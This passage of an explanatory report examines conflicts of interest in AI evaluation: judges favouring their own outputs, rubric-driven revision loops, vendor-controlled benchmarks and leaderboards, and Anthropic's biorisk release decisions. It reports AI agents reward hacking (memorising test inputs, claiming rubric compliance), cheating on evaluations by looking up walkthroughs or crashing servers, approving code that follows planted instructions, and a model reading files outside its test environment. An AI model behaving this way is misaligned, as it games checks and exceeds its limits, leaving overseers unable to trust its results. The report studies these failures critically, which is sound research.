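The vendor has less financial incentive to grade leniently in Outcomes than under per-resolution billing. A lenient grader ends the loop early, and Nowicki and Bhat note that a strict one makes the client run an extra round, so a vendor that charges for computing earns slightly more from strict grading. It still benefits from high pass rates when it advertises the product or wants a client to renew.

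### The gains that vendors report

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success by "up to 10 points" over a standard prompting loop. Success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. Anthropic ran these tests on internal benchmarks. "Up to" describes the best case, and the announcement doesn't give an average, the number of tasks, or who judged success. If the judge used the same rubric that guided the revisions, the score would probably rise even if the documents improved in no other way.

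OpenAI's figures for Presence come from its own English-language support line. The agent resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help, and the Codex-driven process cut handoffs to staff by 15 percentage points in ten days. OpenAI built the agent, runs the phone line and set the quality benchmarks that it says the agent met. The drop in handoffs is a before-and-after comparison, so it could also reflect an easier mix of calls or more callers giving up. The launch announcement names BBVA, SoftBank and IAG as companies that were exploring or testing such agents but includes no results from them.

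### How to measure a judge's preference for its own work

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, higher than the quality warrants. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and they linked this ability to a preference for that text.

A judge that often picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be the best one. To separate the two, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is two places.

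All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 it was 0.97 places, and for the smaller of two models from the Chinese Qwen family it was 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but this is weak evidence of bias because the panel as a whole also ranked them first by a wide margin.

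Removing the rubric hardly changed the average bias, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by less than a tenth of a place. A better rubric or hidden names would therefore probably not eliminate the bias. The study's main weakness is that it used other AI judges as its reference, because the planned review by physicians was still incomplete.

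Ranks are most relevant when a client uses a judge to choose between vendors. In Outcomes, the grader decides whether a single draft is good enough, so scores matter more than ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers 0.02 points higher than outside judges did, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own 0.09 points lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, possibly because it scores other models' answers even more harshly.

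Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid relying on other AI judges by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. They take the criteria that an answer truly fails and count how often the judge marks them as met. Self-preference is the ratio

false passes on the judge's own work ÷ false passes on unrelated models' work,

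with each side expressed as a rate. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On programming problems it was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because it made few false passes on other models' code. It judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so even a modest rate of false passes on its own code gives a large ratio. Its own mistakes may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest one. On simple writing instructions, most judges' ratios did not differ significantly from 1.

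On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of four to five points out of 100. That is about half the largest gain Anthropic reports for Outcomes.

### Whether a fresh context or another company's judge helps

A fresh context does remove one kind of bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models each rated the same code and computer actions twice, once in a new conversation and once as something the model had apparently just done itself. The models were more lenient in the second case. The leniency depended on the action's position in the conversation, and telling a model outright that it was the author had little effect.

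On a set of programming tasks, a model rating code in a fresh context rated a randomly drawn correct solution higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated its code in the same reply. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

These results support Anthropic's decision to separate the grader from the agent. (Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.) But the judges in Ansari and colleagues' study also saw the answers in a fresh context, without names, and still favoured their own. A fresh context stops a grader from defending what it has just done, but it doesn't change the grader's preferences, which the agent shares if both run on the same model.

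What the grader reads also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI agents to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The grader in Outcomes avoids this problem because it can't see the agent's reasoning. Hall and Thompson consider it an open question whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company.

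Switching to a different model from the same company may not be enough to prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 comparisons among four families of freely available models, in which no judge rated its own output. Candidates still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and accounting for this shrank the measured effect by 61%. These models are older, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

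*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on the same answers from three models. It found no significant preference for any of the three models among judges from the same family.

A judge from another company is still safer, and several judges from different companies are even safer. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. A panel also can't correct a bias that its members share. In Ansari and colleagues' medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may often be better, but an agent could also learn to pad its answers to get a higher rank.

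### Why a rubric that guides revisions is no longer a neutral test

In Outcomes, the grader returns the failed criteria to the agent, which tries again until it passes or runs out of attempts. This is a sensible way to improve a document, but a pass after retries is weaker evidence of quality than a pass on the first attempt, because the agent has had more chances to satisfy the grader.

If every draft is inadequate and the grader has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance that one passes within n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three attempts and 88% for 20. This assumes that the grader's errors are independent, but the same grader will often miss the same flaw every time, so some bad drafts pass at once and others never do. The agent also revises using the grader's comments, so it may fix only the flaws the grader can detect.

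Coding agents provide the closest experimental evidence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave them 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agents could run repeatedly while revising. A second, hidden set of tests covered only the same features but combined them as a real user would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query.

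The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its revisions. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs. The paper describes the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing what the user wanted. Some of the gap probably came from honest attempts whose parts didn't work together, but in both cases the visible score was a poor measure of whether the software worked.

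Rubrics written in ordinary language have the same problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model to give medical advice by rewarding answers that met more criteria on a rubric. The model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which were written by physicians and were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of those criteria was not to bury the referral in a long text.

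The fall looked smaller when the researchers graded the answers with a judge from the same family as the training judge. A vendor that checks its agent with a grader from the same family as the original could therefore underestimate the fall.

A stronger judge reduces grading errors but doesn't eliminate them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained models against both a weak and a strong judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited on medical questions, the share that three leading models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, much as Anthropic's grader accepted an official filing without checking that it was the latest.

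Even after training with the strong judge, which model evaluators preferred depended on whether they used the rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and it's much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

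An agent can also try to get a higher grade by claiming that it succeeded. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models in training began to write that their answers were correct or met the rubric, and that the judge could reward them for it. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to ignore these claims and quote supporting text for each criterion about content.

All these language experiments changed the model over hundreds of training steps. Outcomes allows at most 20 rounds and doesn't change the model, so the harm is probably smaller. But its agent gets a written explanation of each failure, which is more informative than the single number used in this kind of training.

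A rubric that uses a weighted sum also lets an agent make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere, as the restaurant agent could in Foundry. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped related criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them and avoided a listed failure. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Outcomes already has a similar rule, since one failed item was enough to send the charging brief back.

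*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so the model can't tune itself to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in machine-written rubrics before training starts. A client could borrow both ideas by rotating some of its criteria and trying to write a bad answer that passes a generated rubric.

### Keeping some criteria from the agent and the vendor

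A client can find out how much of an improvement is real by withholding a second set of criteria. For example, a hypothetical insurer's agent might write recommendations on 200 home insurance claims. The visible rubric requires each file to cite a policy clause, list the documents received and recommend a payment.

The insurer's staff keep three further criteria to themselves. The clause must cover the damage, every document listed must be in the file, and the payment must be within 5% of what an experienced assessor would award. As in SpecBench, these criteria add no new demands, because a competent recommendation would meet them anyway. Staff score the first drafts and the final versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

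| Files meeting all criteria | First drafts | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible rubric | 124 (62%) | 188 (94%) | +32 points |
| Hidden criteria | 120 (60%) | 132 (66%) | +6 points |

The vendor could truthfully report a gain of 32 points on the client's own rubric. On the hidden criteria the gain is 6 points, and even that is uncertain. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

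√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points, so a true gain of zero would be quite compatible with the result. Because the same 200 claims appear in both columns, the insurer can get a more precise estimate by counting how many files changed from fail to pass and how many went the other way. At ten minutes a file, scoring both versions takes about 67 hours of staff time, so a smaller random sample may have to do.

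The hidden criteria must also stay off the vendor's platform. If the insurer runs them as a second rubric in Outcomes, Anthropic stores the text and the agent may get the feedback. Running Promptfoo on the insurer's own computers avoids this only if the judge runs there too, because a judge hosted by OpenAI would receive the criteria with every file. Explaining to the vendor why 68 files failed also reveals the criteria, so the insurer then needs new criteria for the next test.

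## Benchmarks and leaderboards made or paid for by the companies they rank

A client that can't afford to write its own hidden criteria and mark vendors' work against them will often compare vendors on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring models, or on a leaderboard that ranks them. A ranked company may have paid for the questions, practised in private or built the test itself. The results still look more independent than a vendor's sales figures because every company faces the same test and an outside organisation often runs it.

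### FrontierMath and the company that owned the questions

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer checks the result, so the scoring leaves little room for judgement. The conflict of interest concerned who could see the questions and answers.

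Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December, with a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch then named OpenAI as a funder but did not disclose who owned the problems or could read the answers until January 2025, after complaints.

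Some of the complaints came from the mathematicians who had written the problems. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch conceded that its contract had always allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the company had agreed verbally not to. But a company can benefit from seeing test problems without training on them. Its engineers could use them, for example, to choose between versions of a model or to decide which branches of mathematics need more training data. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the 50 problems whose solutions were withheld.

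When Epoch tested the public version of o3, it scored about 10%, but OpenAI's headline figure had been over 25%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI had also published a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, or that the two sets of problems differed (180 in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's). The ARC Prize Foundation said the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release. None of these explanations involves leaked answers, but most mean that the higher figure was a poor guide to what a client could buy.

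The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the withheld set was not properly secret. He noted that OpenAI would still own and see the 50 problem statements and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. The objection has some merit, although any company that runs its model on its own servers receives the questions once someone tests the model.

The set's size was probably a bigger limitation. Suppose a model truly solves 25% of problems it has never seen. Its score has a standard error of 6.1 points on 50 problems and 2.7 points on the other 250, so the standard error of the difference is

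√(6.1² + 2.7²) ≈ 6.7 points.

Epoch would need to see a gap of about 13 points to be fairly confident that the model had an unfair advantage on the 250, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and its website now states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The ownership has not changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350.

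The corrections generally raised scores but left the rankings mostly intact, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Claude Fable 5, made by OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, led the hardest tier with 88%, even though OpenAI had access to the problems.

### Private rehearsals on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each opponent was. The chance that model A beats model B is

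1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400)).

A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51%.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version it had entered on Arena was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to Surge AI, a company that sells training data, the customised version used bullet points, bold text and emojis to answer someone who asked the time.

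Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested many versions in private. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models with about 5,800 battles collected from the site between January and March. In those battles they identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google, but none from an academic laboratory. The leaderboard for image questions had another 16 from Meta.

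Arena published scores only for models that their makers released, so a company could test several versions and keep the weaker scores unpublished. Even if all the versions are equally good, the best of several scores will be too high on average. Bond issuers do something similar when they show investors only the best of several credit ratings.

To see how much difference a second entry could make, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

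Arena replied that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error. This is correct, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that error. Arena's stronger objection was that the gain in the paper's simulations depends on how widely the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena itself estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release.

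Eleven points is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck. But a company's versions usually differ in other ways too, and more votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the version voters like best. Arena considers this choice a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable if clients want what voters want, but few clients would choose the version of Llama 4 that Surge AI described.

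Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response, which stressed that it publishes only the released model's score, did not address this selection. The hidden scores would also help outsiders judge how reliably a company builds good models. A company whose 27 versions all score about 1,250 has probably done better work than a company with one version at 1,260 and the other 26 far below.

Companies also get data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the test questions. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different. The two sides also disagreed about what share of the traffic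 went to open models. The paper's estimates add up to 38.6% when every downloadable model is counted, which is close to Arena's figure of 40.9%.

The researchers had a conflict of interest too. Several worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models, and that any company could do the same. In its reply, Arena disputed many of the paper's claims but not the count of 27.

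Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of April 30, 2026. They adopt some of the paper's recommendations:

| | Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from private tests | Publish them all | Arena tells only the company, which can also withdraw the model early |
| Private versions per company | A public limit, for example three at a time | Several, if Arena has capacity |
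| Retired models | List them all | Public list |
| Choice of models for each battle | Favour those with the most uncertain scores | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |

When a company releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena now labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 it had proposed this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must also now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and with customised entries like Meta's, but a company can still test many versions and keep the failures private.

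Arena also has more money at stake now. It began selling evaluations to companies in late 2025, and within eight months its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that clients pay by use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. A company unhappy with its ranking could cut its spending quickly. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* describes the companies on the leaderboard as Arena's backers and mentions money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

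Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that Arena depends on its reputation more than its competitors do, because the public leaderboard is its main asset. This gives Arena a good reason not to change votes or scores, but less reason to avoid rules that suit large customers, such as unlimited private testing, because few readers of a leaderboard look at its rules.

### GDPval, a test on which the builder came second

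OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of professional work, in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human's without being told which was which.

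OpenAI chose the tasks, recruited the experts, ran the models and published the results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. The experts rated its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's app so that the model could use a new file-creation feature. OpenAI's researchers also found that better instructions and supporting software improved GPT-5's results, with the instructions alone adding five points. They reported these experiments separately, although they could have put the improved GPT-5 in the main ranking and left the rival models as they were.

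The experts graded work with the labels removed, but the models' habits remained. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who preferred one model could sometimes have guessed which model had done the work.

The choice of tasks mattered more. On tasks with plain text answers, GPT-5 beat the human expert 22% of the time and Claude 14%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. If OpenAI had built GDPval mainly from plain text tasks, GPT-5 would probably have come first without anyone misreporting a score.

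A company that builds a test can clearly publish a result that favours a competitor. But one such result is limited evidence about the company's other tests. Suppose half of all builders are impartial and find a competitor in the lead half the time, and the other half tilt their tests so that this happens only a fifth of the time. After one report of a competitor in the lead, the probability that its builder is impartial rises from 50% to

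(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 71%.

These figures are invented, and they assume that companies publish every result. If some companies drop a test when they don't like the outcome, outsiders can't tell from the published tests how often that happens.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result whichever company's model came first, because every company that sells AI benefits if clients believe that models are close to matching experts. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and don't require conversation with colleagues or access to a company's own software, which makes them easier than much real work. Patwardhan and colleagues list these limits and found that models did worse with less context. A client that takes 47.6% as a forecast for its own office would still probably be too optimistic.

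Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Its ranking is out of date because both companies have since replaced the ranked models with much stronger ones.

### Data companies that rank their customers

Scale AI sells AI laboratories the human-written examples and ratings they use to train models. It also ranks models on its own leaderboard, SEAL, with private questions and expert graders. In June 2025, Meta, one of the companies Scale has ranked, bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Before that, Scale had several competing customers, and favouring one would have risked losing the others. The purchase is a good reason to check how Scale ranks Meta's models, though it isn't evidence that the rankings are wrong.

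A data company could favour its customers even if it tried to be fair, because its experts may prefer answers in the style they teach. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulated this with two AI models in place of two companies' experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the new models' answers to 805 other questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time.

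On an Arena-style scale, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as judge and 81 points behind with Claude as judge. Both judges compared the same answers, so the difference came from the judges. The experiment can't show which judge was closer to the truth, and human experts may be less consistent in their tastes than a single AI model. But the result suggests that experts from a competing data company could rescore a random sample of the answers as a practical check.

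*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that evaluators declare their financial ties to the companies they rank. It also considers internal barriers between departments, like those used in finance. Declarations would at least help readers decide which rankings to check first.

Data companies also criticise other rankings. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. According to Sacra, Surge uses public benchmarks to help sell its data and research, so it gains if clients trust expert graders more than Arena's volunteers. Some of its examples are still convincing because readers can check them without trusting Surge. In one, voters preferred an invented fact about *The Wizard of Oz* to a correct answer.

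### Published questions and secret ones

Publishing a test lets competitors check it. Any company can rerun GDPval's 220 published tasks with its own graders and look for mistakes in the instructions or files. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check its calculations, but they still can't see the scores of models that companies tested privately and never released.

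Keeping a benchmark's problems secret can let errors go unnoticed for longer. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, and an internal review found errors that readers might have spotted much earlier.

But companies can more easily tune their models for a published test, and a model can learn the questions from copies on the web even if its maker never meant to train on them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* cites research in which models that did well on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did significantly worse when researchers altered the questions.

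Agents with internet access can look up the answers during a test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the Center's records for cheating and found agents reading online walkthroughs for a set of cybersecurity challenges. In at least 0.3% of the records, an agent solved a challenge this way. The highest rate of cheating, 4.8%, was on one of the Center's internal tests, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the weakness they were supposed to find. Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent this second kind of cheating, which depends on the scoring program accepting an unintended solution.

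Many benchmarks publish some questions and keep the rest secret. If a model does much better on the published ones, its maker has probably tuned it to them. This comparison works only if someone other than the model's maker holds the secret questions. OpenAI has all 1,320 tasks in its GDPval benchmark, while its competitors have only the 220 published ones, so the comparison could expose tuning by Anthropic or Google but not by OpenAI.

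Epoch AI can publish mathematics questions without giving away the answers by using unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a set of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer can verify any solution. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* adds 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and the proof can be verified automatically using Lean, a proof-checking language.

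If a benchmark uses unsolved problems, its sponsor can't see the answers in advance. But each problem can be used only once, since later models can copy a published proof. The method also doesn't suit most of the work that clients buy agents for, because no program can prove that a legal memo is sound or that a customer got the right advice.

Someone has to check the questions and scoring of those tests for faults. In October 2026, Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits the quality of AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch has a stake in FrontierMath's success, so a review of that benchmark would be more convincing if another organisation did it. That organisation would need OpenAI's permission to see most of the problems.

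## AI laboratories deciding whether their own models are safe to release

The companies that build the most capable AI models also test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and then decide whether to release them. A high score on these tests can delay a release or limit who may buy the model, so the company gains from a low score, unlike on FrontierMath or Arena. A model looks safer than it is if testers give it too little time, too few tools or poor instructions, even if they report every result honestly.

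AI companies do most of the safety testing of their models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, describes risk assessment as a job for internal teams, who first test what a model can do and then test the protections around it. It says companies bring in outsiders "where appropriate".

### From a threshold to a system card

Anthropic works under a Responsible Scaling Policy that it wrote itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

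- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can stand in for the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing a new weapon.

To decide whether a model has crossed them, the company takes four steps:

1. It tests several versions of the model during training. One is a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do.
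2. Experts try to use the model for dangerous work, and automated tests score it on narrower tasks.
3. Anthropic weighs the results, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and chooses the protections.
4. It publishes a system card with the release, describing the tests, the results and the decision. A separate risk report periodically covers all its models.

Anthropic set thresholds in advance for some of the CB-1 tests. It treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed CB-1, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. The protections include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

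The CB-2 decision depends mainly on expert opinion. Specialists used Mythos 5.1 to develop catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a 3 on the scale), but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

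With only three experts, the absence of a 4 is weak evidence. If a quarter of all qualified chemists would give the model a 4, the chance that none of three would do so is 0.75³, or 42%. With ten chemists, it would be 0.75¹⁰, or 6%.

A 16-hour exercise produced contrary evidence. Five teams of biologists and AI specialists, two of which included plant disease experts, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of teams with these experts from those of teams without them, and the best team without them beat one of the teams with them on every measure. Helping generalists match specialists is close to what CB-2 describes, although this was a defensive task with only five teams. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

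*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But the reviewers thought that the decision relied too heavily on a few people, and that one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, might have understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on the test, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (chunks of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They weren't certain that this lowered the model's score, but if it did, the error favoured Anthropic.

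The reviewers' strongest criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the biology decision. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had helped build the RNA test, and independent experts had graded the crop exercise. But the reviewers wanted an outsider to check the conclusion, with access to the unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had already done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports. It also supplies tests that Anthropic uses, so it has a working relationship to protect.

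### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, after judging that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same model with stronger biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The company had a lot at stake, because its shares began trading ten days later, according to the Associated Press.

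In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the main evidence in Anthropic's system card, which comes from two research exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. In the first exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

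Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know how much higher the estimate would have had to be to change it. Graders had estimated that Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, saved 8.4 working days. If the two exercises were comparable, the estimated time saved rose by 79% and the verdict stayed the same. The verdict may well be right, since a model could save a biologist three weeks without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. But Anthropic's definition of CB-2 has no numerical threshold that would let an outsider predict the verdict from the results.

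Anthropic had reached the same verdict at least three times since June. It called the judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models (Anthropic, 2026). It held the same verdict "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1, which showed modest gains over Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 then reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Modest steps can add up to a large change, and Mowshowitz doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

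Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but still applied expanded biology safeguards, so the verdict affected the protections less than its wording suggests. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that companies make many decisions in the grey area between the two thresholds, and proposes adding warning levels there. These would also make it harder for a company to treat all models below the final threshold alike.

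An AI laboratory's protections can fail, and outsiders may have no way to notice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report and downgraded a verdict from February. The company deserves credit for the correction, but the public learned of the error only because Anthropic chose to look for it and publish what it found.

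### Who could have overruled Anthropic

Under the policy Anthropic published in 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint directors. The board could in principle replace a chief executive who ignored its objections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists later changes to governance and review, along with updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. The company can therefore rewrite the thresholds it applies. An update can make a threshold stricter or clearer, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

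Outside evaluators cannot veto a model's release. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, their input "contributes" to decisions about risk and launch. Anthropic also decides how serious their findings are. When a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment, Anthropic published the incident and rated it low severity.

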